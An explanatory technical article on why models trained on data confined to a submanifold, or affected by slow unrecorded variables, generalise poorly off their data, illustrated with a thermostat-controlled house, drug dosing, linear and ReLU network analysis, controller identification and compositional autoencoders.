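# Where learned priors fail to generalise: slow hidden variables and training data confined to a submanifold

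## Two situations in which a trained model's assumptions go untested

Machine learning fits a flexible function, called a model, to recorded examples. A model generalises if it also predicts well on cases outside those examples. Where the examples don't determine the answer, the model's prediction depends on assumptions that its designers built in or that it picked up in training. Those assumptions are likely to be wrong without anyone noticing in two situations: when the training data vary only within a thin slice of the states the system could be in, and when the outcome depends on a slowly changing variable that nobody records.

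A house with a thermostat shows how training data can end up confined to a thin slice of the possible states. Suppose the owner sets the thermostat to 22 °C, logs the indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and heater output every 15 minutes for a year, and trains a model to predict the next indoor reading. The log has about 35,000 rows and covers both frost and heatwaves. But the house is cold inside in almost none of the rows, because the thermostat turns on the heater before it gets cold. If the owner uses the model to predict how fast the house would warm up from 12 °C, the log has no data to check the prediction against.

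Kidney decline can be a slow, unrecorded cause when a doctor uses a model to choose a patient's drug dose. The model uses the patient's chart, which records age, weight, blood pressure, past doses and how the patient responded to them. Over ten years the patient's kidneys, which clear the drug from the blood, slowly fail, but nobody orders the test that would show it. The model's predictions stay accurate from month to month. In year nine, a dose that was safe in year two harms the patient, although the chart looks much the same.

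### States, slices and hidden variables

The state space of a system is the set of all configurations it could be in, with one dimension for each quantity that can vary. The owner logs three quantities, so the state space is three-dimensional and each row of the log is a point in it. The thermostat squeezes those points together. In steady weather a house loses heat in proportion to the gap between indoors and outdoors, so to hold the indoor temperature constant the heater must supply

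u = k (T_in − T_out)

where u is the heater's output, T_in and T_out are the two temperatures, and k measures how leaky the house is. With T_in fixed at 22 °C this becomes u = k (22 − T_out). Anyone who knows the weather now knows the other two quantities as well, and through the heating season every point lies on a single line.

The training data lie on that line, which is a submanifold, a lower-dimensional surface inside the state space. States outside it are off-manifold. A direction that leads straight off it is a normal direction, and the training data do not vary in that direction. For example, cooling the house to 12 °C while the weather and the heater stay the same moves the state in a normal direction.

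In real houses, sun, visitors and a slow thermostat scatter the points a little, but the slice stays thin. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) simulated a year in one house under two standard heating controllers and checked which combinations of indoor temperature and heating signal occurred. The combinations fell within a narrow band because only weather and occupants disturbed the house.

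The patient's kidney function is a latent, or hidden, variable, meaning that it affects the data but is not recorded in them. Its correlation time, roughly how long its present value helps predict later ones, is years. For a draught from an open window, it would be minutes. *Contraction*, a University of Rhode Island lecture note, starts from a system whose full present state determines its future. If some variables are dropped, predicting the rest requires their past values as well as their present ones. If the modeller ignores the past, the remaining variables behave as if partly random. *Contraction* recommends keeping the slow variables and dropping the fast ones, because then only the recent past matters, and it has little effect over long times. The patient's chart does the reverse, recording things that change between visits and omitting the one that changes over a decade, so 120 monthly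 visits amount to one observation of kidney decline.

Two models can fit the house log equally well and still disagree about the house at 12 °C because their learned priors differ. A learned prior is the set of assumptions, from design and training together, that a model uses to answer questions its data do not settle. Inductive bias is the part of the learned prior that comes from the architecture and the training method. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would fix it uniquely. On the idealised line, the warm-up rate from 12 °C is not identifiable, since a century of the same log would only add points to that line.

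Later sections deal mostly with world models and reward models. A world model predicts how states change, often under chosen actions, and the house model is a very small one. A reward model, also called a preference model, scores outcomes after training on human judgements, usually a person's choice of the better of two. In both cases another program often searches for actions that the model rates highly, and nothing inherent in that search keeps it within the region covered by the training data. In the simulation by Koch and colleagues, a controller that learned by trial and error visited a much larger part of the state space than the ordinary controllers did. A model trained on the ordinary controllers' records would have had to extrapolate over much of that larger region.

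### What a low held-out error guarantees

In its commonest form, training means minimising average error on a fixed dataset. Given n recorded inputs x_i with outcomes y_i, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction is from the truth, the procedure adjusts the model f to make

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

as small as it can. The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation. A model could score well here by memorising the examples, so developers set some of the data aside, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part they kept back. This is the held-out error.

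Testing on held-out data is a good check on memorising, but its guarantee is narrow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. That average weights each state by how often it occurs, so states that never occur get a weight of zero. The house model's held-out error would therefore be the same whether it was wrong by one degree or by fifty at 12 °C.

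The guarantee fails differently for the patient. A random split of ten years of charts puts visits from every year in both the training and held-out data, so the held-out error measures accuracy only for that mix of stages of illness. Holding back the most recent years is a better test, though it can only catch a change that has already begun. Splitting by date does not help with the thermostat house. *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020) retrained models of a real building on records from February to June and tested them on records from September to November. The site's controllers had kept the rooms within fixed bounds around 23 °C, presumably in both periods, so the retraining needed special care.

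In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, for example, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) had more than three years of data from a Swiss apartment. They trained an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, to predict a bedroom's temperature three days ahead, and compared it with their own network, in which a small physics module forces heating to warm the room and cooling to cool it. Although the LSTM fitted the training data far better, with an average error of 0.76 against 1.91 on the paper's scale, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

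Held-out error was at most a weak sign that something was wrong with the LSTM. Averaged over three training runs, the physics-based network had the lower error, at 1.78 against 2.17 for the LSTM, but the runs overlapped, with the best LSTM scoring 1.92 and the worst physics-based network 1.93. These figures could not show that the LSTM had the effect of heating backwards. Di Natale and colleagues attributed the fault to an "input coverage problem". People heat their homes in winter and cool them in summer, so even several years of records contain no heating in July, and neither does the held-out data.

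Koch and colleagues tested the cold house more directly, in simulation, where the right answer was known. They trained one model on a year in which a controller was set to 22 °C, and another on a year in which they deliberately ramped the heating up and down. Then they started the house from a range of indoor temperatures, applied heating levels from off to full power, and checked whether each model correctly predicted the direction of the next temperature change. The first model was right in 76% of cases and the second in 96%. In unfamiliar conditions, the predictions of models trained without deliberate variation often drifted back towards values typical of their training data.

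A third model, trained on many controlled buildings, scored 54%, close to chance. This hints that training on more houses does not make up for a lack of cold ones, but the comparison is not clean, because the other two models had trained on the test house and this one had trained on other houses. The experiment concerns a single simulated building, and the authors call their look at extrapolation superficial.

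D'Amour and colleagues draw a distinction that helps separate the house from the patient. Sometimes the data vary too little to distinguish a sound model from an unsound one. They connect this to a lack of positivity, the statistical requirement that every combination of circumstances under comparison has some chance of appearing in the data. Many different models then reach the same held-out error, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. In experiments on vision, medical imaging, language and health records, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed tests. The thermostat house is a case of this kind, because a good model of it may well be among the candidates but cannot be identified from the log.

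They separate this from structural failure, in which the best possible score on the training data requires the wrong model. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things not visible in the photograph, so a network that did not use the ink would have scored worse. The patient's case is closer to structural failure, because the input lacks information that matters and the best available predictor relies on a proxy for it. When the missing information is a slow variable, the proxy can keep working for years.

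### Where the pairing comes from

The two situations first appear side by side in a forum thread. In 2022 Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued in a post that "causal confusion" might limit the scaling approach to AI, in which developers train ever larger networks on huge fixed datasets by minimising average error. A model is causally confused when it is wrong about which parts of the world cause which. In their example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream whenever the sun shines. A model trained on data that records the clothes and the purchases, but not the weather, may treat the shorts as the cause of the purchases. The sun is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other.

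Shorts predict ice cream sales quite well, but the prediction fails when someone acts on it. Handing a person a pair of shorts is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take, and it does not increase ice cream sales. Kirk and Krueger argued, with a short numerical example, that more diverse data would not fix this as long as the weather stayed unrecorded. They expected the failures to appear when developers let a model trained only to predict start acting, since its actions would create situations absent from its data. A later forum text, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, raises the same concern in symbols: a model that acts needs P(X | do(A)), the probability of X when someone sets A, while a static dataset supplies only P(X | Y), the probability of X when Y happens to be observed. Kirk and Krueger did not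 claim to have settled the matter, and they were least sure whether fine-tuning, a further and smaller round of training, could correct what the first round got wrong.

A commenter replied with a narrower worry about two cases. The first was unobserved latent variables, "particularly ones which act on a very slow time scale", and the second was training data that vary only on a submanifold of the full state space. The commenter guessed that the right architecture might solve the submanifold problem. They thought the problem of slow hidden variables was "genuinely super hard", but were not sure. They added that internet text holds a lot of information about these variables, so perhaps it contains the solution.

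This is a few sentences of opinion with no experiment behind it, but the narrowing is reasonable. Sunshine comes and goes hundreds of times a year and affects other purchases in a shopping record, such as sunscreen, so a large model with enough of the record might infer that something like it exists. A variable that barely changes over the course of the record gives the model much less evidence. The guesses are also specific enough to be proved wrong, and researchers disagree about each of them.

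**Can built-in structure replace missing variation?** The commenter was hopeful because an architecture that reduces everything to small local interactions needs data covering those interactions, but not every overall arrangement. The Swiss apartment offers some support, because a few lines of physics gave the network the correct sign for heating and cooling, which the LSTM had not learned from three years of records. However, the guarantee covers only the effects Di Natale and colleagues built in, which are those of heating, cooling and the temperatures outside and next door. They say plainly that it does not extend to sunshine through the windows. Sceptics can fairly ask who will supply the correct structure for systems less well understood than the heating of a room.

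A model with enough memory might be able to infer a slow hidden variable from long ordinary records. Failing kidneys, for example, should affect how a patient responds to successive doses, and the model might detect that change. Much depends on how many separate histories there are. A hospital has thousands of patients, each with their own decline, so a change that is slow in any one patient appears many times in the data. A forecaster of a national economy has one history, in which a slow variable may have changed direction only once or twice.

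More rows from the same thermostat lie on the same line, so scale can help only if it adds different kinds of data, such as text. A model trained on medical textbooks may have learned about the kidney failure that the chart leaves out, but it might not use that knowledge when it predicts a dose.

For the house, the most direct remedy is to turn the heating off and observe the result. *Self-Excitation* (2015) found that even a simple two-zone building under thermostat control needed such deliberate disturbance before an algorithm with no prior estimates could learn its thermal behaviour. However, *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that these experiments are often infeasible in occupied buildings because of the discomfort and cost. For the patient, varying the dose experimentally would be dangerous, and a blood test would be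 more useful.

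## Why data that never leave a submanifold cannot settle behaviour off it

However long a thermostat log runs, it leaves open how fast the house would warm up from 12 °C. The same problem arises in a model with only two inputs, which is small enough to work through by hand. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, start from a regression that predicts an outcome g from two inputs, x and y:

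f(x, y) = w_x x + w_y y

Training adjusts the weights w_x and w_y. Suppose x varies freely in the training data while y is zero in every row. The data then lie on a line in the plane, and y is the direction normal to it.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from initial weights, usually small random numbers, and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average squared error. For w_y, the size of each move is proportional to

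(1/N) Σ (w_x x_i + w_y y_i − g_i) y_i

where N is the number of rows. Every term has y_i as a factor and every y_i is zero, so w_y never moves. Training brings w_x to its best value and leaves w_y at its random start. If w_y started at 0.8, the finished model predicts that the outcome rises by 0.8 for each unit of y. A start of −0.8 would have given the opposite prediction. Both models have the same error on the training data, and on any held-out data from the same line.

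More rows would only add zeros to the sum. Changing the training method doesn't help either, because every value of w_y fits the data equally well, so the data can't determine which one a method selects. Some methods select the smallest weights that fit, which sets w_y to zero because of the preference for small weights, not because of any evidence in the data.

### When the data vary slightly off the line

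Now let y vary a little, with standard deviation s and independently of x. There is then a single best value of w_y, and the usual formula for the standard error of a regression slope gives its precision. If random noise with standard deviation τ affects the outcomes, the typical error in w_y is about

τ / (s √N)

N must grow as 1/s² to keep this error constant as s shrinks. With τ = 1 and s = 0.01, an error of 0.1 requires √N = 1,000, so N is about a million rows. If x has a standard deviation of 1, estimating its weight to the same precision takes 100 rows.

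He et al. derive the 1/s² rule without any noise in the outcomes. In their version, the outcome depends only on x, but along a curve that a straight line can't fit exactly, and the misfit has the same effect as noise. The error in w_y is proportional to the misfit, so if the outcome followed a straight line exactly and had no noise, even a tiny variation in y would determine w_y.

Gradient descent would still take a long time to get there. Each step removes a fraction of the remaining error in a weight, and that fraction is proportional to the variance of the weight's input, which is s² for w_y. With a step size of 0.1 and s = 0.01, w_x gets ten times closer to its best value in about 22 steps, while w_y needs about 230,000. Someone monitoring the training run would have trouble noticing the error left in w_y, because an error of 0.8 adds only 0.00006 to an average squared error of about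 1. They would probably stop the run with w_y still near its initial value, even if they had a million rows.

He and colleagues prove a slowdown of the same order, 1/s², for networks with many linear layers. Their analysis suggests that the delay may be shorter, closer to 1/s, with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of rows. In their test with s = 0.05, the weights on y converged slowly under both methods. Rescaling y to a standard deviation of 1 before training would remove the delay but would not reduce the number of rows needed, since any error in the rescaled weight becomes 100 times larger in the original units.

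### Deeper networks

A deep linear network passes its inputs through several layers of weights with nothing else in between, so the whole network still computes w_x x + w_y y. Because each layer mixes the two inputs, training can change w_y even when y is always zero. He and colleagues find that, with one varying input, w_y shrinks if w_x starts beyond its best value and grows if w_x starts between zero and its best value. When w_y shrinks, a bound on its final size gets tighter as the network gets deeper. In both cases, the final value of w_y does not depend on how y affects the outcome, because the data contain no information about that effect.

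Most practical networks also apply a non-linear operation between layers, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a ReLU network trained on exactly flat data, the first-layer weights that multiply y keep their initial values, as in the regression. The later layers learn only from signals that come from x. When y first becomes non-zero, the untrained weights send a random signal into layers that were not trained to cancel it. In experiments with three useful inputs and two that were always zero during training, the squared change in the network's output grew with the square of the initial weights on the unused inputs and with the square of the distance from the training data.

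He and colleagues demonstrated the same thing on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The images varied 5.26 × 10¹⁶ times more in their most variable direction than in their least variable one, where the variance was so small that ordinary computer arithmetic can barely distinguish it from zero. The researchers trained a classifier to 98.14% accuracy on test images, then altered its first-layer weights along the least variable direction. Its output for an image of a 2 stayed the same. The two networks disagreed only when the researchers also shifted the image in that direction, so the high test accuracy had not constrained the weights along it.

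Letting y vary a little helps ReLU networks less than the linear rule suggests. The squared change in output fell roughly as 1/(s² N^β), with β between 0.33 and 0.46 depending on the network, whereas a linear network has β = 1. At β = 0.4, reducing the squared change tenfold takes about 300 times as many rows, compared with ten times as many for a linear network. These exponents come from small networks on an artificial problem, and larger networks may have different exponents.

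Developers can also create the missing variation by randomly shifting each training example's inputs while keeping its outcome the same. If they shift only y, the network learns to ignore it, which is correct here because He and colleagues assume the outcome depends only on x. In practice, a developer often doesn't know which directions are normal to the submanifold and has to add noise to every input. Shifting x without changing the outcome makes the examples slightly wrong, so more noise makes the network more stable off the data but less accurate on them. If the data lie on a curved surface, a large shift can also move an example close to another part of the surface, where the outcome is different.

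### Small changes perpendicular to the data

The estimates for ReLU networks by He and colleagues limit how much a network's output can change off the data, but don't show that it must change much. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove that it often does in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The network in the paper has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. Inputs have d dimensions, and the training data lie on a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Training adjusts only the first layer, and because the data lie on the subspace, the components of that layer's weights perpendicular to it keep their random initial values.

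Their first theorem concerns how quickly the output changes as an input moves straight off the subspace. With high probability over the random start, the rate is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of hidden units active at that input. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, the rate is about 0.35 per unit of distance. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the higher this minimum becomes.

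A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that the network changes its answer further along, because other units may switch on or off along the way. The second theorem addresses this by showing that there is a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, in which a large enough shift flips the class of any point on the subspace. If a fixed share of the dimensions is unused and a fixed share of the relevant units is active, the shift needed is at most a constant times the network's output at that point. The length of a typical input grows as √d, so for points near the boundary between the classes, the shift is small relative to the input when d is very large. The shift also takes the input further from every real example of either class, so the flip can't be explained by the input moving closer to examples of the other class.

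The second theorem requires ℓ to exceed 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For 100 hidden units and 100,000 input dimensions, that means more than 65,000 unused dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this large requirement to their method of proof, and they found the effect experimentally at ordinary sizes and in deeper networks. In one test they trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, then searched for the smallest change that would alter the classification of each of 200 randomly chosen points. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a constant increased the size of the change needed off the subspace, but had almost no effect on the size needed within it.

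Their proofs support two remedies. The first is to reduce the variance of the initial weights from the usual 1/d to about 1/d². The network's output then changes at a rate of at most 1/√d off the subspace, so flipping the class takes a change about as large as the input itself. The second is L2 regularisation (weight decay), which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training on the data counteracts this shrinkage only for the weights that matter on the subspace, so the others fade towards zero.

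Both remedies have drawbacks. In the ReLU experiments by He and colleagues, stronger weight decay made the network more stable but raised its training and test error. He and colleagues also show that deep linear networks train very slowly when their weights are close to zero. In one simulated ten-layer network, the weights drifted towards zero and stayed there for about 60,000 steps.

A network that ignores the normal direction gives the right answer only if that direction has no effect. This assumption is sensible for an image classifier given a faint pattern that no real photograph contains, but bad for a network modelling a cold house, because a house at 12 °C loses heat more slowly than one at 22 °C.

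### How data end up on a submanifold

Data end up on or near a submanifold for several ordinary reasons. One is that features often vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Melamed and colleagues measured this for two standard collections. An image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, but 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. For MNIST the figures are 86 and 153 out of 784. Features also vary together in human judgements of written answers if the more accurate answer is usually the longer one.

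Systems that settle quickly also produce data that lie close to a submanifold. When someone pours hot coffee into a cold mug, their temperatures converge within minutes, and the two then cool together. Suppose the temperature difference shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every minute, and a sensor records both temperatures every ten minutes, starting ten minutes after pouring. By the first reading, less than a ten-thousandth of the difference is left. The log therefore contains almost no information about how heat passes from the coffee to the mug, although this happens with every cup.

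Selection can leave data close to a submanifold even when the original population was spread out. Suppose a university admits applicants whose marks in maths and English add up to at least 150, while applicants with much higher totals go elsewhere. Nearly all its students will have totals close to 150. A researcher who had only the enrolled students' records would find that high maths marks go with low English marks, and would have no basis for predicting how someone with 90 in both would do.

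Controllers are the hardest case, because their purpose is to remove variation.

### Data recorded under a controller

Let x be how far a system is from its target and u the controller's action. In the simplest linear case,

x_next = a x + b u

where a describes how the deviation develops on its own and b is the effect of the action. A simple controller acts in proportion to the deviation, with u = −k x. Substituting this gives

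x_next = (a − b k) x

so data recorded under this controller determine a − b k but not a or b separately. Suppose the true values are a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.7. Left alone, the system is unstable, and the deviation grows by 20% at each step. With the controller on, it halves at each step. A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0 also predicts halving, although in that model the controller has no effect at all. The table shows what four models that fit the data perfectly predict for an initial deviation of 1.

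| Model | Next deviation, controller on | Deviation after ten steps, controller off |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 1 (the true system) | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| a = 2.6, b = 3 | 0.5 | about 14,000 |
| a = 0.34, b = −0.23 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |

The last row is, up to rounding, the fit that gradient descent reaches if both weights start at zero. It is also the fit with the smallest weights, which weight decay favours. The recorded pairs (x, u) all lie on the line u = −0.7x, so the combination 0.7a + b is the weight in the normal direction and stays at zero. Its true value is 1.84. The resulting model wrongly predicts that the system is stable without the controller. It also has the wrong sign for b, so it gets the direction of the controller's effect wrong. The apartment model made the same kind of mistake when it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on.

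Everyday disturbances move x, but the controller then changes u to match, so the pair (x, u) stays on the line. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for noise-free linear systems. With n state variables and m inputs, the data identify the system if and only if the recorded states and inputs, taken together, vary in n + m independent directions. Here n + m is two, but the controller leaves only one direction.

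Van Waarde and colleagues also show that some decisions need less than full identification. They consider every system that could have produced the data and ask whether one controller would stabilise them all. In this example, the controller already in use does, because every candidate system halves the deviation at each step when k = 0.7. The data don't support any other gain k′, because the deviation would then be multiplied at each step by 0.5 + b(0.7 − k′), and b could be any number. For the harder task of finding the controller with the lowest running cost, they show that the data must be essentially rich enough to identify the system.

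### Persistent excitation

In control theory, a condition called persistent excitation rules out this failure. To check it, an engineer cuts the input record into overlapping windows of L consecutive values and treats each window as a point in L-dimensional space. The input is persistently exciting of order L if these points span the whole space, so that no flat submanifold through the origin contains them all. A constant input fails for any L above 1 because every window is the same. A long enough random input almost always passes.

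Jan Willems and his co-workers proved a result about such inputs, now called the fundamental lemma, for linear systems whose inputs can steer them to any state. If the input is persistently exciting of a high enough order, any possible trajectory of a given length is a weighted sum of stretches of a single record. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) uses this property to design controllers from recorded data without first estimating a and b. The lemma holds exactly only when there is no noise, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out.

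A controller can need surprisingly little data. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that used recorded data in place of a model to move a system to a target position on flat ground. The theory required at least 51 random inputs. With far fewer, the controller's planning problem had no solution. With 51, the controller performed as well as one that used the exact equations, and more data did not improve it.

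However, the 51 inputs were enough only because the system was linear. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the controller needed more data and some error always remained. Schoellig and colleagues report that extensions of the lemma to nonlinear systems often assume the engineer already knows which nonlinear terms occur.

Safety can also rule out random inputs, particularly if a system is unstable without its controller. A gentler option is to add a small random probe to the controller's usual action. If the probe has standard deviation s, the error in b is again about τ/(s √N), so doubling the probe cuts the data needed to a quarter. Another option is to combine several records, which may satisfy the condition together even if none does alone. If the engineer changes the gain in the example from 0.7 to 0.9 for a while, the deviation shrinks to 0.3 of its value at each step instead of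 0.5. Either record alone, however long, gives only one equation for the two unknowns, but together a − 0.7b = 0.5 and a − 0.9b = 0.3 give b = 1 and a = 1.2.

### Data that are only nearly flat

Real data are never exactly flat, so they always contain some information about behaviour off the manifold, but the thinner the data, the more rows are needed to recover it. With noise of 1 and an off-manifold spread of s = 0.5, 400 rows bring the error in w_y down to 0.1, and plenty of datasets are thick enough for that. The same accuracy takes a million rows at s = 0.01 and a hundred million at s = 0.001. These rows have to be independent, and the 35,000 rows of the thermostat log overlap so much that they count for far fewer. A ReLU network may need even more rows.

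The small scatter in y also has to be real. If y never varies and the recorded scatter comes entirely from the sensor, the scatter carries no information about the effect of y. If s = 0.01 and the sensor adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the fitted slope tends towards a tenth of the true one, because only a tenth of the recorded variance is real. Adding rows makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias. Real scatter can also mislead if it comes from a confounder, such as visitors whose bodies warm the room and go on warming it.

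Even a good estimate of w_y describes only what happens close to the data. If the response to y is a straight line, an error of 0.1 in the slope becomes an error of 1 at a distance of 10. If the response might be curved, the model also needs a weight on y², which varies far less than y when y is small. For normally distributed y, the error in that weight is about τ/(√2 s² √N), so N must grow as 1/s⁴ to keep the error fixed. With the same noise and s = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in that weight takes about five billion rows, compared with the million that are enough when the modeller knows the response is a straight line. Predicting behaviour in a direction the data barely cover, sometimes called hyperpolation, therefore depends heavily on what the modeller can assume about the shape of the response.

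## The case that built-in structure can fill the gap

Assumptions can replace a great deal of data, and with a strong enough assumption the data may not have to vary in the normal direction at all. In the two-input regression, for example, if a modeller knew that y affected the outcome exactly as x does, the weight on x would also determine the weight on y. Such assumptions are hard to find without already knowing the answer.

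### Reading a slice as part of something simpler

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) sorts predictions by where the new point lies relative to the data. Take three data points on the x-axis of a plane, at x = 1, 2 and 4. Their convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which here is the segment from 1 to 4. Their affine hull also allows negative weights and weights above 1, as long as they still add up to 1, so it covers the whole x-axis. Predicting at x = 3, inside the convex hull, is interpolation. Predicting at x = 9, outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, is extrapolation. Predicting one unit above the axis, outside both, is hyperpolation. For data on a curved surface, Ord suggests that hyperpolation would leave the surface at right angles (the normal direction).

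His main example shows that hyperpolation is possible. Suppose scientists measure a quantity very precisely along a line and find that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

If the 400 is the square of a second coordinate y, which happened to equal −20 at every measurement, the formula becomes cos(√(x² + y²)), or cos(r), where r is the distance from the origin. This is a circular ripple, like the one a stone makes in a pool, and the measured curve is a straight cut through it 20 units from the centre. The formula for the whole ripple is shorter than the formula for the cut and has no arbitrary constant.

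The line has only one value of y, but it crosses the ripple at many distances from the centre and many angles. Measurements all along the line therefore help to predict a single point off it. Ord thinks this kind of inference depends on the whole being simpler than the slice. If the whole is more complicated, too many equally complicated surfaces contain the same slice. There may then be no better guess than to copy the slice unchanged into the new direction, as a regression does when it sets w_y to zero.

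Simplicity doesn't always pick a single answer. A ripple centred at y = −40, on the other side of the line, fits the measurements as well as the ripple centred on the origin. At the origin, the ripple centred there predicts 1, the other predicts −0.67, and copying the slice predicts 0.41. Ord prefers the ripple centred on the origin because its formula is shorter, but that is a good reason only if the origin has some physical meaning. He accepts that infinitely many surfaces fit any slice and that there is no canonical way to choose among them, but replies that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation, which people manage with assumptions such as smoothness. This is a fair reply, although assumptions about interpolation can be tested on held-out data and those about hyperpolation can't.

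Ord's approach recovers part of the answer for the thermostat house. In the heating season, the log follows u = k (22 − T_out). Replacing the constant 22 with the indoor temperature gives u = k (T_in − T_out), which is the correct heat balance for a house held at any temperature. When it is 0 °C outside, the formula correctly gives the heat needed to hold the house at 12 °C as 55% of that needed at 22 °C. But it can't predict how fast the house warms up from 12 °C, because that also depends on how much heat the walls and furniture store, which can't be estimated from a log in which the indoor temperature never changes.

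A model can also learn how to hyperpolate from examples. Ord points to systems that turn a photograph into a short video. They can predict along the time dimension from a single moment because their training videos show what followed each opening frame. A model could similarly learn how houses behave when they get cold, but only if some houses in its training data got cold. The model that Koch and colleagues trained on many controlled buildings had no such examples, and it did little better than chance.

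### One local rule applied everywhere

The forum commenter who raised the submanifold problem also suggested that a three-dimensional convolutional network might solve it. Such a network can divide space into a grid of small cubes, called voxels, and predict each voxel's next state from the voxels around it, using the same weights everywhere. This builds in the assumption that one local rule governs the whole space, so the training data need only cover the small neighbourhoods. Some neural weather models share weights across the globe in a similar way.

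A ring of 100 cells, each either on or off, shows how much this assumption can reduce the data a model needs. The ring has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a model with no assumptions would need data on every one to predict what each does next. Now suppose every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on the cell itself and its two neighbours. For instance, a cell might turn on when exactly one of its neighbours is on. Three cells have only eight combinations of on and off, so a table with eight entries describes the whole rule. If the ring starts in a random state, a single step gives 100 examples of the rule, and the chance that they include all eight combinations is over 99.9%. A modeller who knows that every cell follows the same local rule can then predict what follows any of the 2¹⁰⁰ states.

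This works even if the data cover only a thin slice of the possible states. Suppose the second half of the ring starts as an exact copy of the first. Because the same rule applies everywhere, the two halves stay identical, and the record can contain at most 2⁵⁰ states, fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of the total. An unrestricted model would get no evidence about rings whose halves differ, but a model restricted to local rules would still learn how those rings behave, as long as all eight neighbourhoods appeared in the record.

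But if three neighbouring cells are never on together, the data leave that entry in the table blank. Two rules then fit the data, and each additional missing neighbourhood doubles the number of rules that fit. If an entry is filled in wrongly, the resulting error can spread to neighbouring cells at each step, and may have affected the whole ring after 50 steps.

Controllers tend to cause gaps of this kind. A thermostat keeps all the air in a house near 22 °C, so even if the air is divided into voxels, none of them is cold. The outer bricks of the walls do get cold every winter, and heat moves through them as it does through the inner bricks. A local model could use this to predict a cold house, but only if the walls had sensors.

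Long-range forces break the assumption in another way. A planet's motion depends on the gravity of a star far outside any small neighbourhood of the planet. A modeller can get around this by storing the gravitational potential, from which the pull can be calculated, as an extra quantity in each voxel. The potential obeys a local equation, but solving it requires passing information across the whole grid at every time step. The modeller also has to know that such a quantity is needed.

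An unrecorded global variable is worse, because the modeller may see no sign of it. Suppose a hidden switch decides which of two rules the ring follows. If the switch flips often, the same neighbourhood leads to different results, and the modeller can tell that something is missing. If it never flips in the recorded data, all eight entries in the table look certain, but any of them may be wrong after a flip. A local architecture doesn't help, because the switch isn't in any of the neighbourhoods.

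### New combinations of familiar objects

A model generalises compositionally if it can handle new combinations of parts it already knows. In a photograph, the natural parts are objects, and a new combination might be a penguin in a desert. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, by Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, gives assumptions that guarantee compositional generalisation in autoencoders. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into an image. In the autoencoders the paper studies, the list has a separate section, called a slot, for each object.

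The training images must show each object in every position and form it can take, but they need not show every combination. In the extreme case, the combinations shown lie along a curve. For example, if the images show two balls that are always at the same height, the training data lie on the diagonal of a plane whose axes are the two heights. The model has to learn from these images how to draw balls at different heights.

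Wiedemer and colleagues require the decoder to be additive, so that it draws each object separately and adds the results:

image = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + …

where z₁ is the first slot and φ₁ draws the object it describes. This keeps a change to one object from altering how the decoder draws another.

Additivity alone isn't enough, because if the output were a single number w_x x + w_y y, and x always equalled y, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights. The theory also assumes that each pixel responds to at most one object at a time, and that the pixels of one object share information. These assumptions make it possible to identify which changes in the image belong to which object. The set of combinations in the training data must also be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members.

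Under these assumptions, they prove that the decoder will draw unseen combinations correctly. The encoder may still encode them incorrectly, because ordinary training doesn't make it reverse the decoder on images it hasn't seen. To fix this, they mix slots from two training images, have the decoder draw the result, and train the encoder to recover the mixed slots from the drawing. In experiments on synthetic images, autoencoders with additive decoders generalised to new combinations after this training.

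The guarantee fails when one object hides part of another. Decoders usually handle this by making the objects compete for each pixel, so how the decoder draws one object depends on the others. *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory that allows some such interaction if it follows a polynomial formula. The paper examines whether the necessary structure could be built directly into an encoder, without reversing a decoder.

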